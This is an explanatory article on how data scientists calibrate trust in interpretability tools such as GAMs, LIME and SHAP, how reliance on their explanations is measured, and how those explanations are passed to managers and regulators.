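# How practitioners calibrate trust in interpretability tools and pass their explanations to decision-makers

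## Interpretability tools and the people who use them

An interpretability tool, which some authors call an explainability tool, is software that produces an explanation of how a machine-learning model works or why it gave a particular output. The explanation may be a chart, a set of scores or a few sentences of English. Most people who run these tools are practitioners, meaning the data scientists, engineers, auditors and researchers who build or test models. Decision-makers, who approve, fund, release or regulate the models, usually get the explanation from a practitioner instead of running the tool themselves.

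Suppose a data scientist has a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and her manager wants to know whether the company can deploy it. She opens a chart of how age affects the prediction. The curve rises through the twenties and thirties, as expected, but it jumps at exactly 38 and drops back at 39. She has to decide what to tell the manager.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which working data scientists used interpretability tools on a model trained on deliberately altered data. The researchers took US census data from 1994, picked a tenth of the high earners and changed their ages to 38, the average age in the data. Real datasets have the same fault when someone fills in missing ages with the average. A model trained on the altered data learns that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to be well paid,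 so the tool's chart shows a jump at 38 that accurately reflects the model but not the real world. The researchers asked participants to rate how ready the model was for deployment and to describe how they would convince a customer that it was, or was not, the right one to use. They concluded that data scientists over-trust and misuse such tools.

### Models that people can read directly

One way to explain a model is to build it so that it needs no separate explanation. The best-known example for tables of data is the generalized additive model, or GAM, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s. It has the form

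g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the inputs (age, education and so on), E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that training fits to one input. The function g is a fixed conversion that lets the sum represent a probability when the question is yes-or-no. To predict someone's income bracket, the model takes the values of the age and education curves for that person, adds them and converts the total, so the full set of curves describes the whole model.

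Kaur and colleagues used a version from InterpretML, an open-source package from Microsoft. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) explain in *InterpretML* that the program fits the curves by cycling through the inputs repeatedly, making a very small correction to one input's curve at a time. Because the corrections are so small, the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

A readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one, though people often assume otherwise. On the unaltered census data, Nori and colleagues' model and LightGBM, a popular opaque model that combines many decision trees, both scored 0.928 on a measure of how well a model ranks high earners above low earners, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The makers ran this test themselves, with every model on its default settings, but wider comparisons have found similar results. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised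 additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, though their advantage shrank over the years.

The most accurate GAMs add terms for pairs of inputs to the formula above, so that age can matter differently at different levels of education. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a model of this kind on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of more than 30 models. It was less accurate without the pairs on the datasets where they tried removing them. But the pairs also make a GAM less readable. Each one needs a contour map instead of a curve, and Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these maps are often so irregular that a practitioner cannot check them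 against what is known about the subject.

### Explanations added afterwards

Many models have no readable form. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is readable by design, which often leaves "post-hoc" methods as the only option. These methods produce a separate explanation of a finished model. The two that practitioners encounter most often on tabular data are LIME and SHAP. Both are feature attribution methods, which score each input by how much it contributed to a prediction.

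*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a document, and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation. For a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, the output might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME works on any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

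"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives an example of an explanation revealing a flaw that a model's accuracy score did not. A model that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of the posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" were from the atheism group.

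A LIME explanation holds only near the case it was fitted to, and how near depends on settings the user chooses. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that the results can vary with the random copies LIME generates. It adds that the scores do not sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which makes it hard to check that nothing is missing.

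SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for a person and its average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the scores on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is that difference.

Suppose the income model has only two inputs, age and education. With neither known, it gives a person a probability of 0.20 of being a high earner. Knowing only her age raises that to 0.30, knowing only her education raises it to 0.40, and knowing both raises it to 0.70. The share of the rise due to age depends on which input is added first, so the Shapley rule averages age's contribution over both orders.

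| Order | Rise credited to age | Rise credited to education |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Education first | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The two averages sum to 0.50, which is the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.70. For M inputs the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the score for input i, S runs over every group of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the group S comes before i. With two inputs, both fractions are one half.

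Most models cannot run with an input missing, so when an input is treated as "not known", the software fills the gap with values from other people in the data and averages the predictions. The number of groups of inputs doubles with each extra input, reaching 16,384 for the 14 inputs of the census data, so for many models the software samples instead of computing every term.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive scores meets three conditions. The scores must sum to the prediction, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination with other inputs. This is a strong result about how to divide credit, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores answer the user's question. In the example, age alone adds 0.10 and education alone adds 0.20. The remaining 0.20 appears only when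 both are known, and the rule splits it equally. A bar chart with "age 0.20, education 0.30" doesn't show that 0.10 of each score depends on knowing both inputs.

The scores describe how this model moves from its average prediction to its prediction for this person, not what causes her income. They don't show that a degree would raise her pay, and if the model had learned the false jump at 38, her age of 38 would get a positive score. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish why a system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. They add that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions apart.

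### Global explanations, local explanations and dependence plots

Practitioners see these scores in a few standard charts. A local explanation covers one prediction, usually as a row of bars showing which inputs raised or lowered it. A global explanation covers the whole model, usually as a ranking of inputs by their average effect over many predictions. A dependence plot shows how one input's score changes with its value. In a SHAP plot for age, each dot is a person, with age along the bottom and the age score up the side. A GAM's age curve also shows how the score changes with age, but the curve is part of the model itself, whereas the SHAP dots are a reconstruction of how the model uses age.

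The chart a person looks at affects what they notice. In the income case, a global ranking might put age near the top, which seems sensible. A local explanation for a 38-year-old would show a large contribution from age, which also seems sensible unless someone compares it with the same chart for a 39-year-old. Only the dependence plot or the GAM curve shows the jump directly. LIME produces only local explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues tried to compensate by having the software pick a small, varied set of cases for the user to inspect.

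### Tools for the inside of a language model

LIME and SHAP relate a model's inputs to its outputs without examining the steps between. Mechanistic interpretability studies those steps, mostly through a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a text is positive or negative, from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, and researchers or other models then label each entry. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from a different run and measures how the output changes, which gives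 direct evidence of cause and effect inside the model. Some newer tools use a language model trained to describe activations in ordinary sentences. These descriptions are the easiest results to read, but they may be guesses based on what the language model can reconstruct of the original text.

### From the model to the decision-maker

Attribution tools are now routine in some industries. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms that used AI, 81% also used some explainability method, and 64% used SHAP. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 72% held executive leadership accountable for it. In such firms, an explanation may therefore pass from the model to the tool, then to the practitioner, and finally to the decision-maker, and something different can go wrong at each step.

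The model can be wrong about the world. The jump at 38 is one such error, and even a perfect interpretability tool would reproduce it.

An interpretability tool can be wrong about the model. Martens and colleagues describe a credit explanation that cites stable employment when the model doesn't use it. They also describe approximate SHAP scores that rate different inputs as important when the random seed changes. Someone reading the explanation may be unable to notice either fault.

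The practitioner can misread a sound chart, or read it correctly and draw the wrong conclusion, such as by inventing a reason why 38-year-olds should earn more. She may also not know how to test the tool's explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used these methods, and 44% said not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. More respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). In separate interviews, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that only 4 of 15 specialists in language processing thought their explanation methods met their goals. Both samples are small, but they suggest that many users know their tools fall short.

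Practitioners also choose which explanations to pass on. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have been approved if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller loan. The bank withholds a second, equally true explanation, that the model would have approved her if she were a man.

A decision-maker sees only what the practitioner passes on. If a data scientist reports that "age and education drive the model", her manager does not learn about the jump at 38 and cannot tell whether anyone looked for it. He may take the sentence as a fact about what makes people earn more, or as a sign that somebody has checked the model. He may also dismiss a warning that deserved his attention. In the survey of practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, explaining results to end users was as common a difficulty as checking their quality, at 44%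 each. There is much less evidence on how decision-makers understand the explanations they receive. The Bank of England survey counted the firms that hold executives accountable for AI, but did not test how those executives would interpret a SHAP chart.

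## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Research on automation distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People tend to rely on what they trust, but not always. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. A data scientist may doubt a SHAP chart but still rely on the tool by putting the chart in a report for her manager, because her company's rules require one.

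Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automatic navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of the automation.

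In Lee and See's account, misuse includes relying on automation while unknowingly violating the assumptions behind it. A manager who reads an accurate SHAP chart as a list of what causes high pay is misusing it in this sense. Over-reliance on an interpretability tool therefore means either acting on a wrong explanation or drawing a conclusion that a correct one doesn't support. Under-use means ignoring an explanation that is correct and useful. Parasuraman and Riley note that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set an alarm without considering how rare the real event is. Data scientists might similarly learn to ignore odd bumps in dependence plots if most turned out to be harmless.

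### Four things to trust

To act on the age chart from the income model, a practitioner has to trust the data, the model, the tool's calculation and her own reading of the chart. Good evidence about one of these may not be evidence about the others.

If the chart showing the false jump at 38 is a GAM curve, a data scientist can trust the calculation, because the curve is part of the model. Knowing this, she may come to feel that the chart is reliable in general, and tell her manager that people really do earn more at 38. She has then extended her justified trust in the calculation to the data. People can similarly extend their trust in a model to the tool that explains it. The two models that Kaur and colleagues used were each about 90% accurate on test data, which is a reason to believe their predictions, but not SHAP's account of how a model arrives at them. Distrust can spread too. A practitioner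 who finds the jump absurd may blame the software and throw away the chart that would have led her to the faulty ages.

Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how closely a person's trust follows the abilities of a system's separate parts rather than the whole system. They also distinguish calibration, or how well trust matches capability, from resolution, or how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone can have the right amount of trust on average and still have poor resolution. This matters for explanations because trust has to be high where the tool is right and low where it is wrong.

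### Why a matching average is not calibration

Suppose a tool's explanations are right in 70 of 100 cases. Three users each see all 100 and decide which to accept.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right explanations accepted, out of 70 | 65 | 49 | 63 |
| Wrong explanations accepted, out of 30 | 24 | 21 | 6 |
| Over-reliance (wrong ones accepted) | 24/30 = 80% | 21/30 = 70% | 6/30 = 20% |
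| Under-use (right ones rejected) | 5/70 = 7% | 21/70 = 30% | 7/70 = 10% |
| Total accepted | 89 | 70 | 69 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 71 | 58 | 87 |

User B accepts wrong explanations at the same rate as right ones, so she does no better than if she chose at random. Her trust still looks perfectly calibrated, because she accepts 70 of the 100 explanations and 70 are right. Accepting everything would have given her 70 correct decisions instead of 58. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if nobody can detect an AI system's errors, a person should always follow it when it performs better than she does on average, and never when it performs worse. Judging case by case helps only if some of the errors have a pattern that people can recognise.

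User C accepts almost as many explanations as User B but makes 87 correct decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) accounts for such differences by separating how often a person follows an AI system from how well the person can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. A manager who sees only the accepted explanations would have trouble noticing the difference. User B would send the manager 70 explanations and User C 69, but 30% of User B's would be wrong, compared with only 9% of User C's.

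Reporting just one of the two error rates is also misleading. User A has the lowest under-use because she accepts nearly everything. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment. Adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, and also raised their overall score for appropriate reliance. But they overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The authors warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

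### From reliance on advice to reliance on explanations

Simple acceptance rates have another weakness: a person may accept a right answer only because she already had it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's advice, then ask for a final answer. From the cases where the advice differs from the first answer, they compute two ratios:

RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ

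RSR = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance. For each case i, CAᵢ is 1 if the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, and CAIRᵢ is 1 if she then switched to the right answer. RSR stands for relative self-reliance. IAᵢ is 1 if she was right at first and the advice was wrong, and CSRᵢ is 1 if she then kept her answer. CAᵢ, CAIRᵢ, IAᵢ and CSRᵢ are otherwise 0. Schemmer and colleagues call the pair (RSR; RAIR) the appropriateness of reliance. They don't expect people to reach the perfect score of (1; 1) in practice, and they count reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone.

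Taking the user's first answer into account can change the result a good deal. Suppose User C started out right in 50 of the 70 cases where the explanation was right, and accepted all 50 explanations. Since she accepted 63 in total, she changed her mind in only 13 of the other 20 cases. Her RAIR is therefore 65%, although she accepted 90% of the right explanations. If she also started out right in 20 of the 30 cases where the explanation was wrong, and kept her answer in 16 of them, her RSR is 80%.

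Researchers have not settled on one method. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and ten used a simpler one that checks whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. The two can classify the same behaviour differently. If a person starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, the simpler approach counts this as over-reliance, whereas RAIR and RSR exclude the case. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, so most of the experience with these measures comes from people who are neither practitioners nor decision-makers.

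In an experiment of this kind, Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people recruited online judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model. Half also saw LIME highlights on the words that had influenced the model. RAIR was 39% with the highlights and 30% without, while RSR was about 70% in both groups. The highlights seem to have reduced under-use of the advice without increasing over-reliance, though the statistical evidence for the rise in RAIR is borderline. Reliance still wasn't appropriate by the researchers' definition, because people with the AI's help did not do significantly better than people alone.

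All these scores measure reliance on a prediction, so the explanation matters only if it changes what people do with the prediction. To score reliance on the explanation itself, a researcher has to redefine the terms. An explanation is right if it correctly describes the model, even if the model is wrong about the world, so the researcher must know what the model computes. The person's first answer becomes her belief about the model before she sees the chart, such as whether the model treats 38-year-olds differently from 39-year-olds. Many people will have no such belief, and RSR can't be measured for them because it requires a right first answer that a wrong chart could change. The person's final answer has to be the conclusion she draws from the chart, because she can accept a correct chart and still draw a wrong conclusion from it.

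The researcher also has to record separately whether the prediction was right. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) points out that few studies acknowledge that an explanation can be wrong when the advice is right. A person who follows such advice gets full marks on a prediction-based score but may have learned something false. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) found this misinformation effect in an experiment with 160 people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) adds that the incorrect explanations in that experiment left people worse at the task when they later did it without the AI. It counts only three studies that directly varied whether explanations were correct.

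### Questionnaires, ratings and planted faults

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and the most common one for AI has 12 statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They collected words connected with trust, had 120 people rate how closely each was related to trust or distrust, and had others compare 30 of the words in pairs. They then wrote a statement for each cluster of similar words, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". They called the scale a proposal and said that researchers still needed to test whether ratings and actual use fell together as a system got worse.

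Later assessments disagree about the scale's quality. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, in *Trust in Automation* (2025), note that the original participants rated single words and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the scale skews answers towards the positive. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, are more favourable. Their participants read descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car, and gave clearly higher scores to those that performed well. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. This evidence is useful, but it is limited to stated intentions about systems that participants had only read about.

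Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so that one average could cover both. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that the answers fitted two separate dimensions better than one. McGrath and colleagues' data also split into two dimensions. With interpretability tools, a practitioner can be confident in SHAP's mathematics but wary of what a particular chart implies. A single average would give her the same middling score as someone with no strong view.

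Even a perfect trust questionnaire would not measure calibration, because a score of 6 out of 7 is too high for a bad tool but may be about right for a good one. Trust scores also do not track behaviour closely. In the hotel-review experiment, people followed correct advice more often with the highlights, but average trust was 4.40 with them and 4.45 without. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust scores and how often they agreed with an AI system's advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. People who consulted the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Questionnaire statements about "the system" are also ambiguous for a practitioner, who may have the model in mind for one statement and SHAP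 for the next.

Confidence ratings are more specific, because people give them for each answer. They are informative only if the researcher compares confidence on right and wrong answers, since an average can hide the same failure as User B's. Averages can still be a warning. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) asked data scientists ten questions about a model and its SHAP charts. The experts among them rated their confidence at 6.1 out of 7 on average but got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

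A rating of whether a model is ready to deploy comes closest to what a manager has to decide. But it is hard to interpret because it combines the person's views of the data, the model, the tool and the business risks. Some of Kaur and colleagues' participants favoured deployment even though they had noticed something suspicious, and a high rating alone would not distinguish them from people who had noticed nothing.

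Researchers who plant a fault know the right answer because they made the fault. Kaur and colleagues chose theirs after interviewing six data scientists about problems they met at work. Besides the ages of 38, they gave one type of employer three different names and used data that was decades old. Of 11 participants, one spotted the duplicate names and ten saw the problem with the old data. But the researchers had asked outright whether the model would work on current data, whereas for the duplicates they asked only how type of employer related to income. A detection rate therefore depends partly on how strongly the question hints at the fault. It also measures only what people miss, so to measure under-use, researchers have to include sound charts and count how often people reject them. To test trust in the tool's calculation, they have to show people an explanation that is itself wrong,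 not just one based on faulty data.

### The lack of feedback

The crew of the *Royal Majesty* learned that their navigation had failed when the ship ran aground. Users of interpretability tools rarely get such a signal that an explanation is wrong. A bank can check its model's prediction once it learns whether a borrower repaid, but nothing the borrower does will show whether her job history contributed as much to that prediction as the SHAP chart indicated.

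Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They cite a study in which workers adapting to new technology based their trust first on trial and error, then on understanding, and finally on faith. A practitioner using explanations has very little trial and error to start from. She can study the process, but knowing Shapley's rule doesn't tell her whether the software has approximated the scores well for her model. She is left to judge by the tool's reputation or by whether its explanation agrees with what she already believed, which an unfaithful explanation can also do.

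If the model predicts well after deployment, she may also wrongly take this as confirmation of the explanation that came with it. Her manager may be even more likely to make this mistake, because the model's results could be the only feedback he gets.

Experiments don't always provide the missing feedback either. Schemmer and colleagues told their participants how they had done on two practice reviews, but not on the 16 that counted. At work, a practitioner has to create the feedback herself, for example by planting a fault in her own data or trying the tool on a small model whose workings she already knows. Many of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed didn't know how to run such checks.

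## Faithful explanations and merely plausible ones

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, and plausible if it seems right to its reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the explanation has legal consequences.

The age curve with a jump at 38 is faithful but not plausible, since few readers would expect the jump. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) includes an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. It reproduces an experiment with two models trained on images of handwritten digits, one with the correct labels and one with random labels. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction, looked similar for both.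 A map that traces the outline of a zero suggests that the model recognises zeros by their shape, but the model trained on random labels had learned nothing about digits.

Trust in an attribution tool should depend on whether its scores are faithful to the model and whether they answer the user's question. Most known problems with Shapley scores concern whether they answer that question rather than whether they are calculated correctly.

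### Credit split between redundant inputs

Suppose the income data record education both as a qualification and as years of schooling, and each can be worked out exactly from the other. Suppose also that adding the second column leaves the model's predictions the same, since it gives the model no new information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the features' Shapley scores change anyway.

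In the earlier example, age scored 0.20 and education 0.30. With three inputs there are six possible orders. Age adds 0.10 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.30 in the four where it follows at least one education input, so its average rises to 0.233. Each education input adds 0.20 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.40 in the one order where it follows age but precedes the other education input, and nothing in the remaining three, so its average is 0.133.

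| Input | Score with education recorded once | Score with education recorded twice |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.200 | 0.233 |
| Qualification | 0.300 | 0.133 |
| Years of schooling | not in the data | 0.133 |

Age is now the top input, although the model's prediction for each person is unchanged. This matters for fairness audits. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) notes that a high score for a protected feature such as age or race may raise legal concerns. If a harmless-looking feature closely matches a protected one, two auditors can get different scores for the protected feature depending on whether they treat the other as a separate input.

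This calculation fills in a missing input from people who share the known values, so years of schooling reveal the qualification. Much SHAP software instead draws missing values from the whole dataset. That avoids giving credit to an input the model does not use, but it can create impossible people, such as someone with a doctorate and eight years of schooling. The training data contained no such people, so the model's predictions for them are more or less arbitrary, yet they still affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but treated the artificial ones fairly, so the explanations did not show the discrimination.

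Exact duplicates are an extreme case, but many datasets have strongly correlated inputs. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can at once be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every input. In their example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. Income can come out as the top factor in about half the runs and debt-to-income ratio in the other half, so the reason the lender gives a rejected applicant depends on the seed. They found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models cuts the reversals to below 1% but leaves some inputs tied. The average also describes a group of models, whereas the lender will probably deploy only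 one.

A ranking is not a good guide to which inputs to drop, either. *MinShap* (2026) points out that an input can get a positive Shapley score even if it adds nothing once the others are known.

### Scores read as causes or as advice

A practitioner may know that the scores describe the model and not the causes of income, and still take them as advice on what to change. Kumar and colleagues give a counterexample with a single input:

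f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

Suppose x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that the average prediction is also 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the Shapley score for x is +2. Since the score is positive and x is above average, she might conclude that raising x further would help. But 2 is the highest prediction the model can give, and at x = 2 the prediction falls to 1. The score compares her prediction with the average, so it doesn't show how the prediction would change if she raised x.

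Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, every input gets the same score, whatever its value. For example, with inputs of 1 and 10, the prediction is 10 and each input gets a score of 5.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a much more general result that covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case. It showed that when models are as flexible as a typical neural network, two of them can have identical attribution scores for a person but respond in opposite ways to a small change in an input. No rule for reading the scores can therefore guarantee better results than guessing when someone wants to know whether raising an input would help or whether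 the model relies on something it should ignore.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that scores are usually misleading for the models people train in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They criticise a study of clinical trials for concluding that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival because their Shapley values were close to zero. A score of zero doesn't justify that conclusion. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which the only relevant input scores exactly zero and irrelevant inputs get nonzero scores.

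### Averages that hide an important input

Practitioners can't read thousands of local explanations, so they usually start with a global ranking of the inputs. The SHAP package produces this ranking by averaging the absolute values of each input's scores.

| Input | Size of score for 95 people | Size of score for the other 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hours worked | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
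| Investment losses | 0 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Investment losses rank last, although for five people they matter six times as much as age. A manager who sees only the ranking has no reason to ask about them.

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained on the 1994 census data. Capital loss ranked eighth by average score but second by range, the gap between an input's highest and lowest scores, because a few people had extreme losses. Averages can also exaggerate how widely an input matters. Capital gain ranked third by average, but it was among the three most influential inputs for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a much lower average but was in the top three for 34%.

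In the summer of 2020, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers experienced with interpretability tools. All ten used rankings of inputs by average score in their work, and some used them to tell other people what a model had learned. Seven took part in the main study, four working with the census model and three with a model of mortality risk. Each saw a notebook with the average-score ranking and detailed plots of every input, then a second notebook that added three rankings: by the range of scores, by that range without the extreme scores, and by how often an input was in a person's top three. With each notebook, the researchers asked participants what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside machine learning, and what they would do next to debug it.

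Five of the seven participants looked for inputs whose position changed between rankings and tried to find out why. One traced the high average for capital gain to outliers. Another found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible and probably came from missing or mistyped values. Participants also became less sure of their first answers. "So now I'm a little confused," said one, who no longer knew which ranking to trust. Participants complained most often about the time it would take to compare all the rankings.

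The study can't show that the added doubt was better calibrated, though it looks healthy. Everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so a second look at the same model may have caused some of the doubt, and the researchers did not check whether the later answers were more accurate. I would put most weight on the finding that the detailed plots in the first notebook already contained much of the same information, but did little to reduce people's confidence until the extra rankings made it obvious. The study included no managers, so how they would interpret four rankings, or one, remains untested.

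### Faults that nobody suspected

LIME exposed the faulty "Christianity" and "Atheism" model because the telltale words were visible in the posts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when users don't know what to look for. A spurious cue is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. They planted three such cues in image models: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In one case they tagged the hand X-rays of all the children below puberty, so that a model meant to estimate bone age could learn to rely on the tag. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to the class paired with that cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of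 the time.

Attribution maps for the faulty model highlighted the tag when an image contained it. But a practitioner who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose those images, and maps of images without the tag did not reliably reveal the fault. The methods worked poorly on the blur even when it was present. They also highlighted the tag for sound models that did not use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible spurious cues and not others. These are the median ratings:

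| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A concept test measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. People clearly rejected a faulty model only when they used this method and had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues call the methods ineffective for unknown cues. That seems slightly harsh for attribution maps, since unwarned users rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one. Still, they gave the faulty model a 3, the middle of the scale, and a practitioner who is undecided about a model may well release it.

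*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded with a different way of scoring explanation methods, and argued that some may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Its scores measure how much information the explanations contain, while the user study tested whether people notice that information, which is what matters for deployment.

### When the methods disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the results often conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. The data scientists used explanations for their own work and for customers and managers. Almost all of the time, 22 of them used more than one method, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed. The data scientists considered methods to disagree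 when they differed on the top inputs, the order of those inputs or the direction of their effect. Nearly all thought the raw scores could not be compared between methods.

The researchers turned these descriptions into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

They applied six measures to LIME, a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but two random lists would share 71% of their inputs on average, because each list had five places and the data had only seven inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than a tenth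 of the time. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, while two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

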